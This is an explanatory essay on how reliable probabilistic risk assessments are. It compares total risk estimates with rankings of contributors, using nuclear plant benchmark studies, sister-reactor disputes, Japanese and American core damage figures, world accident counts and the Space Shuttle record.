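Errors in two estimates are correlated when the estimates share, for example, a failure database, a type of pump, or a method for estimating operator errors. Even a correlation of 1 does not guarantee the order, because the variance of the difference between the estimates is then (σ₁ − σ₂)², which is zero only if both are equally uncertain. A sequence that needs two failures of a poorly understood valve is more uncertain than a sequence that needs one, so a shared error can still reverse their ranking.

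### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

For a lognormal estimate with a σ of 1.40, the standard deviation is about 2.5 times the mean. Adding n independent estimates of equal size divides that ratio by the square root of n. With a hundred sequences it falls to 0.25, so the total's relative uncertainty is a tenth of each sequence's. This is why, as Siu and colleagues observed, the total has a much smaller spread than single contributors. In the invented reactor, the ratio for the total is still 1.8 because the blackout dominates it.

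If the errors are perfectly correlated and equal in size, the ratio stays at 2.5 regardless of the number of sequences. Compared with independent errors, correlated errors therefore make the ranking more reliable and the total less certain. By preferring rankings, the engineers are in effect assuming that most errors in a PRA are shared.

Ignoring correlation can also bias the average. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same type to fail, and the analyst is unsure of the failure rate for that type. If the true rate is high, it is high for both valves. The Electric Power Research Institute's guidance, *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. An analyst who squares the mean rate gets too low an answer, because the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean. If the rate is lognormal,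 the answer is too low by a factor of e^(σ²), or about 7 when σ is 1.40.

Fleming found that reviewers had caught errors of this kind in real PRAs. Some of those PRAs had understated the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material by factors of three to ten. The mistake puts accidents that require the failure of identical parts too low in the ranking, and leaves accidents that require a single failure where they were.

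### Uneven caution

Siu and colleagues describe a common way to save effort. Analysts start with pessimistic assumptions everywhere, then replace them with realistic ones in the sequences that look important. Suppose the first pass overstates each sequence at the invented reactor tenfold. The analyst refines the blackout estimate, which falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, and then the pipe break estimate, which falls from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. The total is now well below the limit, so the analyst stops, and the cooling loss keeps its inflated value of 10⁻⁵.

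The final total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 60% too high, an error that would rarely mislead anyone. But the cooling loss now makes up 42% of the total instead of 7%, and ties with the blackout for first place. Applying the same caution to every sequence would not have changed the ranking.

Fleming suspected that the nuclear industry had a bias in the other direction. Plant owners worked to reduce the largest calculated contributors, but nobody made a comparable effort to check whether the small ones had been underestimated. A sequence can be at the top of the list because it is dangerous or because the analyst overestimated it. A second look corrects the overestimates, but underestimated sequences stay near the bottom and don't get reviewed. Over repeated revisions, this lowers the calculated total and hides some important sequences.

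### Sequences that the computer discards

A model of a real plant can have more minimal cutsets than a computer can handle, so the software drops those whose probability is below a cutoff, which underestimates the probability of failure. The software also usually adds up the probabilities of the cutsets it keeps, which overestimates the total because two cutsets can occur together. For a system that fails when any three of its six parts fail, each with a probability of 0.1, adding gives 0.02 when the exact answer is 0.016. This overestimate is negligible when failures are rare.

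Epstein and Rauzy (2005), in *Can we trust PRA?*, checked these shortcuts with binary decision diagrams, which store every combination of events compactly and allow exact calculation. They solved all 181 sequences of a large nuclear model. The standard method gave wrong frequencies in a significant proportion of cases and, to a lesser extent, wrong rankings of components. They also gave a hypothetical example of how discarded cutsets can add up. A program that keeps a thousand cutsets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and drops a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each understates the risk by a factor of about ten. They warned against drawing firm conclusions from one test model, but thought their results were enough to raise the alarm.

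Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, reused earlier importance scores for 20 components or events, calculated by an exact method and a standard one. The top two were the same, in the same order, under both methods, but the item ranked third by the exact method was sixth by the standard one. When Borgonovo split the 20 into two arbitrary groups of ten and added up the scores, one group had 42% of the total importance by the exact method and 43% by the standard one. In this example, errors in individual scores largely offset one another within a group, so ranking the groups was more reliable than ranking individual items.

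Later work was more reassuring about totals. In the handbook chapter *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies*, Rauzy acknowledged the argument that approximate results are good enough for models this large. Tests he published in 2018 support this for the total. In all three models, a small number of cutsets accounted for most of the accident probability, and lowering the cutoff further eventually made little difference. Because Rauzy compared the totals with results at the lowest cutoff the computer could manage, rather than with an exact answer, the tests show that the totals had stabilized but not that they were correct.

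The same paper warned that rankings of basic events may show "a chaotic behavior" as the cutoff changes. The reason is clearest for risk achievement worth, the factor by which the total would rise if a component were certain to fail. A very reliable valve might have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and appear in one cutset, with other events whose combined frequency is 10⁻⁴ a year. The cutset's frequency is then 10⁻¹¹ a year, and dropping it changes the invented reactor's total by less than one part in a million. But if the valve were certain to fail, the cutset would add 10⁻⁴ a year and the total would be 7.7 times as high. The software has already discarded the cutset, so it reports a risk achievement worth of 1, which means the valve's failure would not change the total.

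Fleming confirmed that this happens in practice. Some components with a calculated value below 2, a common threshold for special attention, should have been above it. Fleming added that many programs cannot report how much risk they have discarded. Jung, Yang and Ha (2005), in *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis*, built such estimates into their software. *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation* instead proposes adding a second threshold that depends on how probable a cutset could become. In tests on a complete Level 1 model of a French reactor, this method reached the same accuracy with far fewer cutsets.

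Cutoffs also make the result depend on how finely the analyst divides events. If an analyst splits one failure into a thousand causes, a cutset that was above the cutoff can become a thousand cutsets below it. Rauzy pointed out the paradox that refining the model then lowers the calculated risk. This also distorts the ranking if only one system is modeled in such detail, because that system will look safer.

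### What an importance score leaves out

Importance scores also depend partly on conventions, which exact calculation would not settle. Fleming reported confusion among practitioners over whether to count common-cause failures when scoring a component. At the invented reactor, the independent failure of both diesels contributes 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, so each diesel has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.27, the same as the operators' failure to switch the pumps. Including the diesels' common-cause failure raises each diesel's score to 0.67, two and a half times the operators' score.

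A manager also cannot always add scores together. Each diesel scores 0.27 for its independent failures, but both scores come from the same cutset, so preventing the failures of both would still remove only 27% of the risk. Borgonovo showed that Fussell-Vesely scores add up when either failure is enough to disable a system, but not when both are necessary. Some other measures have no valid definition for groups. Borgonovo and Apostolakis had proposed a measure that always adds up, based on each input's share of the change in the total when all inputs change slightly.

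Risk achievement worth also depends on why a component is unavailable, because the reason may change the other probabilities. If a mechanic takes one diesel out of service, the other fails with a probability of about 0.021 and the total rises 14-fold. If the diesel fails for an unknown reason, the cause could be contaminated fuel, which could also disable the other diesel. The probability that the other diesel fails is then nearly 0.05, and the total rises 33-fold. Standard software often sets the component's failure probability to one without adjusting the others. Fleming also found that scores often missed equipment whose failure starts an accident, and equipment that the model includes only as part of an operator's action.

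### When the practitioners' rule holds

A ranking is more trustworthy than a total when most of the error is common to all the items and changes them in the same proportion. This is nearly true of two versions of one cooling system if one team analyses both with the same failure data and the same degree of caution. The NRC's 1979 instruction allowed comparisons between items that were similar enough, which in effect required their errors to be correlated.

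The gap between two estimates also has to be large enough for their ranking to be reliable. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, a threefold difference is good evidence of the order, but two unrelated hazards need a difference of more than twentyfold. Broad groups are safer to rank than single components. The analyst also has to choose a cutoff that suits the importance measure, because one that suits the total may be too coarse.

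The total is more reliable when it combines many sequences with independent errors and no single sequence dominates. The total and the ranking both depend on a reasonably complete list of sequences, although the sequences on an incomplete list can still be ranked correctly against each other.

Analysts cannot determine from a single PRA how strongly its errors are correlated, because they assume a correlation when they calculate the uncertainty. An assumption that affects every sequence cannot be detected from the results until someone else analyses the same plant with different assumptions.

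## Studies that changed the method or the team

When analysts repeat a PRA with a different method, or a second team analyses the same plant, the comparison indicates how much the result depends on the analyst rather than the plant. If the total changes but the ranking does not, the change resembles a shared error, and rankings are more trustworthy when errors are shared. These comparisons measure consistency rather than accuracy, since two teams can agree because they made the same mistake.

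### Six reactors and twenty topics

In the early 1980s the NRC paid for a study that was close to an experiment. In *Insights into PRA Methodologies*, Gallagher, Lofgren and colleagues (1984) took the finished PRAs of six American plants and divided the analysts' work into twenty topics, such as the choice of failure data and the treatment of operators' mistakes. For each topic they defined a minimal method and one or more that required more work. The most demanding would take one person an extra two to six months. For operator errors, the minimal method was to assume that people fail at any task one time in a hundred.

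Where a PRA had gone beyond the minimum on a topic, the team worked out what its results would have been with the minimal method and everything else unchanged. They then graded the difference by its effect on the dominant sequences, the few that make up most of the total.

| Impact level | Effect of the extra work |
|---|---|
| 1 | No apparent change in which sequences are dominant or in their order |
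| 2 | Slight rearrangement of the dominant sequences, with none joining or leaving the list |
| 3 | Major rearrangement, or a slight one with a minor exchange between dominant and lesser sequences |
| 4 | Slight exchange between dominant and lesser sequences, and perhaps a moderate change in the view of the plant's weak points |
| 5 | Major exchange between dominant and lesser sequences, and a major change in the view of the plant's weak points |

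Gallagher and colleagues used ranking as their main measure because they thought it more useful than the total, then usually called core melt frequency, for understanding a plant's weaknesses. For nine topics, they also had enough information to estimate the change in core melt frequency. The table gives one impact level for each PRA that departed from the minimal or usual method.

| Topic | Impact on order | Effect on core melt frequency |
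|---|---|---|
| Recovery actions by operators | 5, 5, 5, 4, 2 | Cut by factors of 7 to 34 in four plants, no change in one |
| Operator errors during an accident | 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | From an 11-fold cut to a 1.9-fold rise |
| Search for initiating events | 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 | Up to a 1.9-fold rise |
| Equipment in harsh environments | 5, 1, 1 | No estimate |
| Failure data for rarely tested equipment | 5 | 1.9-fold rise |
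| Frequency of initiating events | 4, 4, 2, 1 | No estimate |
| How much equipment is enough to prevent damage | 4, 4, 2, 1 | No estimate |
| Control logic that starts safety equipment | 4, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 | No estimate |
| Operator errors before an accident | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | Up to a 3.3-fold cut |
| Electricity supply | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | Up to a 1.5-fold rise |
| Systems that share supplies or components | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | No estimate |
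| Common-cause failure of equipment | 3, 2, 2, 1 | Up to a 1.2-fold rise |
| Grouping of initiating events | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | No estimate |
| Long-term cooling after an accident | 3, 1 | Up to a 1.2-fold rise |
| Maintenance and testing records | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | No estimate |
| Plant-specific failure data | 2, 1, 1, 1 | No estimate |
| Linked human errors | 2, 1, 1 | Up to a 1.1-fold rise |
| Other interactions between systems | 2, 1, 1 | No estimate |
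| Style of event tree | 2 | No estimate |
| Means instead of medians | 1 | No estimate |

Recovery actions had the largest effect. Crediting recovery means allowing for the chance that operators will repair a failure or work around it, for example by starting a pump by hand when the automatic signal fails. The minimal method assumes they never do. At the plant with the 34-fold cut, several long-term cooling systems gave the crew many ways to restore cooling, and seven sequences dropped off the dominant list. At another plant, the list shrank by half and no longer included the sequence that had ranked first, a small pipe break followed by a failure of high-pressure water injection.

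Harsh environments changed the ranking of accident sequences at one of three plants. Its analysts calculated the conditions that equipment inside the containment building would face during an accident, and assumed that anything exposed to conditions worse than it was designed for would certainly fail. This raised the estimates for seven sequences about a hundredfold, none of which would otherwise have been dominant. New sequences moved to the top of the list, and some others, including failures to shut the reactor down, dropped off it. Assuming certain failure is pessimistic, so the new ranking may partly reflect the analysts' caution.

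Using maintenance records made very little difference to the rankings. In four PRAs, analysts spent an extra month or two going through plant records to find how often and for how long equipment was out of service. The figures were mostly close to industry averages, and the ranking changed slightly or not at all. Using a plant's own failure data instead of generic data had equally little effect. Small, scattered errors in many inputs therefore seem to have little effect on a ranking. The large changes came from decisions about what to include in the model and from crude assumptions about people.

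### When only one of the two changed

Gallagher and colleagues found that effects on the total did not match effects on the order one-to-one. Their results include 37 cases with both measures. The total changed by a factor of two or more in nine of these, and in seven of the nine the impact on order was at level 4 or 5. The impact on order was also at level 4 or 5 in seven cases where the total changed by less than a factor of two. A large change in the total therefore usually came with a large change in the order, but the order often changed substantially while the total stayed nearly the same.

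This counts against the view that rankings are more robust than absolute probabilities, but doesn't refute it. A factor of two and a level 4 impact aren't measured on the same scale, and an exchange of minor items near the bottom of the list can count as level 4. At one plant, crediting recovery reduced the total by a factor of nine, but the three sequences that dropped off the list had been among the least important on it. An owner who had worked down the old list from the top would have wasted little effort.

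For operator errors during an accident, a detailed analysis changed the total much more than the ranking at one plant and did the reverse at another. At the study's plant 4, it gave error rates consistently below one in a hundred. The total fell 11-fold, but only a few sequences changed places. At plant 5, the total not quite doubled, but a whole class of dominant sequences disappeared because one important error was ten times less likely than the minimal method assumed. The first result would follow if the inaccuracy in the estimates was mostly shared across tasks, and the second if it varied from task to task.

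Omitting an initiating event can distort a PRA's ranking of contributors more than its total. Analysts at plant 2 examined the support systems one by one and found that a loss of compressed air for instruments could start an accident. That event led to three of the 16 dominant sequences, including the largest, but adding it raised the total by only about 30%. A similar search at plant 3 identified three electrical distribution points whose failure started eight of the 14 dominant sequences, and adding them nearly doubled the total.

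Some rankings changed because of how analysts divided events, not because of anything in the plant. The analysts of plant 4 treated several causes of one type of disturbance as separate events, so each looked small and pipe breaks looked more important by comparison. Dividing events this way can change their ranking without changing the total. Gallagher and colleagues considered this a case where more work gave a worse result.

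For rarely tested equipment, plant 5's analysts took failure probabilities from equipment that operators test monthly and increased them in proportion to the longer interval between tests. Nobody knew whether failures increase in that way. The assumption nearly doubled the total and added at least three sequences to the list of dominant sequences.

The review also found mistakes in all six PRAs, two of them serious. One PRA had counted duplicate sequences, which made up a quarter of its list of dominant sequences. In another, a dominant sequence included operators forgetting to switch off pumps, but the pumps could not have been running because the plant had no power.

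The study has limits as an experiment. Grading the impacts took judgement, though a second team checked doubtful cases. The study left out fires, floods and earthquakes, and it describes its results on common-cause failure as being of questionable value because none of the six PRAs had used the best methods of the day. Most importantly, it compared careful methods with deliberately crude ones, which should differ more than two careful analyses would.

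### Several teams, one system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy ran a more direct test by giving several teams the same problem. Poucet (1991) reviewed four such exercises in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*. They covered systems reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and accident-sequence modelling. The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainty in current practice and eventually to agree on standard procedures. Because every team analysed the same plant, any spread in the answers had to come from the methods, the data or the analysts' judgement.

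The exercise on common-cause failure used a real system from the Grohnde reactor in Germany, the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the normal supply fails. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams had to identify the ways its redundant parts could fail together, model them and estimate their probability. Teams that identify different shared causes will rank the system's weaknesses differently, but if they agree on the causes and use different data, they may differ only in the probability they estimate.

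One contractor's report on the exercise, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warned that mistakes in adapting data borrowed from a system with a different number of redundant parts lead to extremely pessimistic results.

The invented reactor shows how this can affect a ranking. The probability that a shared cause disables both of its diesels is 0.0006. Suppose a similar plant has four diesels, any one of which is enough, and the analyst uses 0.0006 for the loss of all four. If only one in ten of the causes that disable two diesels would disable four, the correct probability is 0.00006. The calculated frequency of the blackout sequence is then 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, while the true frequency is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. With the other two sequences unchanged, the calculated total is about twice the true total, but the blackout ranks first instead of last.

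Human reliability analysis, the part of a PRA that estimates how often operators will make mistakes, also had a benchmark exercise. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise*, reported that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, including some from industry, electricity companies and licensing organisations. Here too the teams could be compared only with one another, because researchers needed to watch real operators to find out whether any team was right.

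### Predictions and simulator crews

In the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, while teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks and which tasks would be hardest. The US HRA Empirical Study ran a similar test at an American plant's training simulator, but had more than one team apply each method. Teams using the same method still made different predictions, so part of the disagreement in HRA comes from the analysts and would remain if everyone used the same method.

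Studies of this kind can test the predicted order of failure probabilities better than their predicted size. If most crews fail at one task and nearly all succeed at another, the first is clearly harder. But if all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure probability could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence, because 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. It would take about 3,000 simulator trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that operators fail less than once in a thousand attempts. The crews' results could therefore expose a method that ranked easy tasks as hard or gave low probabilities to tasks that many crews failed, but they could not confirm the small probabilities that PRAs assign to routine actions. Errors in those probabilities directly affect the total risk estimate.

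### The dispute over sister plants

Pairs of reactors with nearly the same design provide a rougher comparison. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000) used several such pairs to attack the NRC's growing reliance on PRA. The report came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety.

Its best-known comparison is between Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same Westinghouse design and the same owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). TVA calculated one core damage accident per 26,525 years for Sequoyah and one per 3,030 years for Watts Bar, so Watts Bar, the newer plant, looked almost nine times as dangerous. TVA then recalculated the figure for Watts Bar as one per 12,500 years, about twice Sequoyah's frequency. Lochbaum accused TVA of adjusting the calculation until the plant met the NRC's safety goal. Both calculations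 ranked Watts Bar as riskier than Sequoyah, so in this case the ranking was more stable than the absolute estimate. With only two plants, however, the ranking had an even chance of staying the same by luck.

Rankings of risks within plants were less consistent. Engineers built Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas from the same blueprints. In Callaway's PRA, the largest contributor to the risk of core damage was a pipe break that floods a room full of electrical equipment. In Wolf Creek's PRA, the same flood was ten times less likely to damage the core. A small break in the reactor's cooling pipes ranked fifth at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek, with a twentyfold difference in frequency. If one team had been uniformly more pessimistic, the ranks would have matched. Lochbaum concluded that PRAs give "no meaningful insight into relative risks within a plant", which directly challenges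 the practitioners' rule.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a critic chose these two events and they may not be typical. Lochbaum's third pair, the adjacent Indian Point reactors in New York, is less alarming. Different owners analysed them by different methods. The total was 27% higher for unit 3 than for unit 2, a small gap for a PRA, while the frequency of one type of coolant loss was 89% higher. The totals would be expected to differ less, because each is the sum of many accident sequences.

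The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards answered in a letter to the NRC's chairman, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* (2000). The committee argued that sister plants often differ in design and operation, and that PRAs should reflect these differences. Its example was St. Lucie in Florida, where the two units use different fuel assemblies and one has many more control rods. Emergency procedures, management and control room layout can also differ. The committee said that NRC staff investigate such differences when a PRA supports a decision, and that Lochbaum had to rely on outdated summaries because the newer PRAs were not public.

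This is a fair objection to treating every gap as an error, but the letter did not discuss any of Lochbaum's own pairs. A difference in design does not easily explain a gap between two plants built from the same blueprints, and it cannot explain why the figure for a single plant, Watts Bar, fell fourfold. The committee also conceded the central point that the team of analysts and its approach affect the results. Engineering societies were then drafting a quality standard for PRAs, which the committee expected to reduce that effect.

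### Japanese and American reactors

A quarter of a century later, large differences remained between countries. In July 2026, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues presented *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment in Pittsburgh. The paper compared published core damage frequencies for pressurized-water reactors of the same generation. It counted only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, and left out internal floods where possible. The 11 Japanese units averaged 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year and the American ones 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, almost ten times as much. Some of the Japanese figures were as low as those of much newer reactor designs.

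Narukawa and colleagues found several partial causes of the gap between the Japanese and American results. Japanese databases give lower failure rates for some important equipment, including diesel generators and pumps, and for a few items the difference is about tenfold. Loss of electrical power contributes heavily at many American plants, but other kinds of accident also have higher frequencies there. The extra safety facilities Japan required after the 2011 Fukushima accident cut the calculated frequency by only about half. The age of the studies did not explain the gap. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun any PRA with the other country's data, so they could not work out how much each cause contributed.

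They concluded that the low Japanese figures are not a direct measure of safety. Past revisions support their caution, since many Japanese estimates have risen since 2004 while American ones have tended to fall since the 1990s, so the two sets of figures have moved closer. They suspect that the earlier Japanese studies used data and assumptions that were hard to defend.

A ranking of plants across the two countries would have the same problem, since it would put nearly all the Japanese reactors first. Even the order of neighbouring reactors can differ between studies. In the American figures that Narukawa and colleagues collected from licence renewal studies, Indian Point 2 has a core damage frequency 42% higher than Indian Point 3, whereas Lochbaum reported the opposite order. Changes to the plants or to what the studies covered could explain the reversal, but a 42% difference between two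 PRAs is too small to establish which reactor is safer.

Comparisons within Japan are easier to interpret. Four of the 11 reactors automatically switch their emergency pumps to a second water supply after a pipe break, and they have the four lowest totals, between 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The other seven rely on operators to make the switch, and their totals range from 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. Failure of this kind of cooling contributes little to the total at the four automated plants and a great deal at many of the others. The two reactors with the lowest totals also have a third relief valve, which gives them a more reliable way to cool the core if the steam generators stop working.

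Here the ranking follows visible differences in equipment, and the plants' analysts worked to similar national standards. This pattern would hold even if the PRAs' figures for operator error were several times too high or too low, so it is better evidence that automatic switching helps than of how much it helps. Some American reactors also switch automatically, but their calculated frequencies, from 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, are all at least three times those of the four automated Japanese reactors.

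## Risk estimates compared with accidents and flights

Testing whether a risk estimate is accurate, and not merely consistent with other estimates, requires comparing it with what happened. Reactors and spacecraft have operated long enough for a rough test of estimates of total risk. Rankings are harder to test because each accident provides evidence about only a few of the many items ranked.

### Core damage around the world

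In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Researchers soon began estimating core damage frequency without a PRA, by dividing the number of reactor accidents by reactor-years. Siu and colleagues collected estimates by Cochran (2011 and 2012), Gallucci (2012), Kaiser (2012), and Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012).

| Estimate | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Core damage frequency per year |
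|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran 2011, all power reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran 2011, boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran 2012, all power reactors | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gallucci | 6, plus near misses | 14,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ (US, inland) and 3 × 10⁻⁴ (world, coastal) |
| Kaiser | 3 | – | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence | 4 | 14,500 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

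American PRAs give a median of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so these estimates are 2 to 40 times as high. The estimates differ widely, mostly because the researchers counted accidents differently. Cochran's list of eleven included a sodium-cooled experimental reactor and damaged fuel at British, French and East German plants. The list of six included only Fermi 1 in Michigan, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors. Kaiser treated Fukushima as a single accident.

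With so few accidents, any such estimate has a wide margin of error, which Siu and colleagues calculated for the list of six. They used 15,182 reactor-years of experience, up to the end of 2013. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of exactly six in T reactor-years is

(λT)⁶ e^(−λT) / 6!

They multiplied this by a prior weight of 1/λ, a conventional way to express ignorance about a rate, to get a distribution for λ proportional to λ⁵ e^(−λT). Its mean is 6/T, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and its 5th and 95th percentiles are 2.6/T and 10.5/T, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. The world has had one damaged core per 2,500 reactor-years, and the true average is probably between one per 1,400 and one per 5,800.

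The formula assumes that the accidents were independent, but a single tsunami caused the three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting Fukushima as one accident reduces the total to four, lowers the mean to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and changes the range to 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. That range is still above the American median. If every reactor in the world had matched that median, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.76, and the chance of four or more would have been under 1%. The average risk of the world's reactors has therefore almost certainly been higher than recent PRA estimates for American reactors.

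### Whether world data apply to one plant

After Fukushima, critics used this gap to argue that PRAs understate risk. Siu and colleagues answered that a pooled count treats all reactors as exchangeable, as if they were identical and their conditions never changed. But plants differ in design, site and operation, and owners have altered them many times, partly because of earlier accidents and PRAs. The NRC's staff gave the same answer when a member of the public objected to the core damage frequency in the licence renewal for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Siu and colleagues still see some value in the world count, because a large gap between it and the PRAs should prompt analysts to re-examine their standard methods.

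Their objection is a good reason not to apply the world's average accident frequency to Davis-Besse, since a Soviet reactor without a Western-style containment is poor evidence about a plant in Ohio. It is a weaker defence of estimates published before an accident, because improvements made after the accident cannot explain why those estimates were low.

American experience alone is too short to show whether the PRA estimates are accurate. One accident, Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years gives a mean frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a range from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ that includes nearly every figure in the American PRAs. If the PRA median were correct, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 17%. American reactors have never had a large early release of radioactive material, so the frequency of such releases is even less certain. Its 5th and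 95th percentiles are 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and Siu and colleagues warn that with no events the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the prior.

An estimate of a single plant's total core damage frequency is practically impossible to test. A plant with a true frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year has a 99.8% chance of running for 40 years without core damage, and a plant with ten times that frequency still has a 98% chance. PRAs of new designs give frequencies from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Showing from experience, with 95% confidence, that a frequency is below 10⁻⁶ per year would take about three million reactor-years without an accident, 200 times what the world had accumulated by 2013.

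Two totals can also agree by coincidence. Recent PRAs imply a probability of about 0.005 per year of core damage at some American reactor. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 implied the same figure for 100 reactors. Siu and colleagues call the match largely coincidental, because the older study gave no numerical estimates for earthquakes, fires or floods. Owners had also changed their plants in the meantime.

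### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. The crews died on two of those flights, when *Challenger* broke up during launch in 1986 and *Columbia* broke up during reentry in 2003. Because every flight was a trial of roughly the same system, the shuttle's record provides a better test of total risk estimates than any reactor's.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

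Feynman compared these opinions with test and flight records. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25. Many were early failures of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket and that great care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubles the risk per flight. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

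The liquid-fuel main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since a mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, his guess implies a 1 in 500 chance of failure per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the risk from the engines at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable.

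Formal studies of the whole shuttle also disagreed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists the main studies. The last column below gives the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights if the estimate had been right for every flight.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | Chance of two or more losses |
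|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% to 0.01% |
| Weatherwax, 1983, using more failure data | 1 in 35 | 90% |
| NASA managers, reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Working engineers, reported by Feynman | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| NASA PRA of limited scope, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 28% |
| Unpublished NASA analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
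| Full-scope NASA PRAs, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 65% to 44% |

The flight record discredits the managers' figure and the 1982 estimate, but it cannot show which of the other estimates is most accurate. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, but the method Siu and colleagues used for reactors gives a range from 1 in 28 to 1 in 380. Analysts wrote the full-scope PRAs after both accidents, so their match with the record is not evidence that they are accurate.

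In this case, crude estimates based on past failures were more accurate than confident judgement. Weatherwax and the engineers were right to within a factor of about two, years before NASA completed its first in-house PRA. The managers were too optimistic by a factor of more than a thousand, an error so large that even a very uncertain absolute estimate could have corrected it.

### What NASA later calculated for the early flights

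The shuttle's risk changed over time, although the comparison above treats it as constant. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the final shuttle PRA, which drew on 30 years of flight experience, to the vehicle as it was at earlier dates. The estimated chance of losing the crew was 1 in 12 on the first flight. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights but had fallen almost tenfold by the end of the programme.

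Hamlin found that risk changed in steps, with the big improvements coming only after an accident had revealed what was driving the risk. Engineers often expect a smooth decline as they learn from each flight. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut total risk by about 40%, and the changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35%. Between these changes, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the external fuel tank. More foam then hit the orbiter, and total risk rose by about 80%.

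If the risk really was 1 in 12 per flight, the shuttle had a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* safely, which would have been lucky but not extraordinary. Those 24 successes were also weaker evidence than they seemed at the time, because at 95% confidence they ruled out only a risk higher than about 1 in 9.

Hamlin's figures are NASA's best reconstruction. They are not an independent check on earlier estimates, because the final model included what investigators had learned from both losses. A different team might well have put the first flight at 1 in 20.

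### How far early estimates fall short

Benjamin and colleagues asked how much to add to a PRA's total risk estimate to allow for what its analysts don't know. They distinguish unknown risks, which nobody has thought of, from underappreciated ones, which engineers know about but rate too low. Both shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew before *Challenger* that cold could make the booster seals fail, and before *Columbia* that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter.

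To measure the shortfall, they used Hamlin's reconstruction to estimate what a good PRA would have given if neither accident had happened. One of them did this by replacing the probabilities for foam strikes and booster failure with the low values assessed at the end of the programme. The risk in the full reconstruction was about five times this adjusted estimate just before *Challenger*'s last flight, and about three times by the 87th flight. The method is rough because it uses the risk of repaired hardware to approximate what analysts would have believed about the original.

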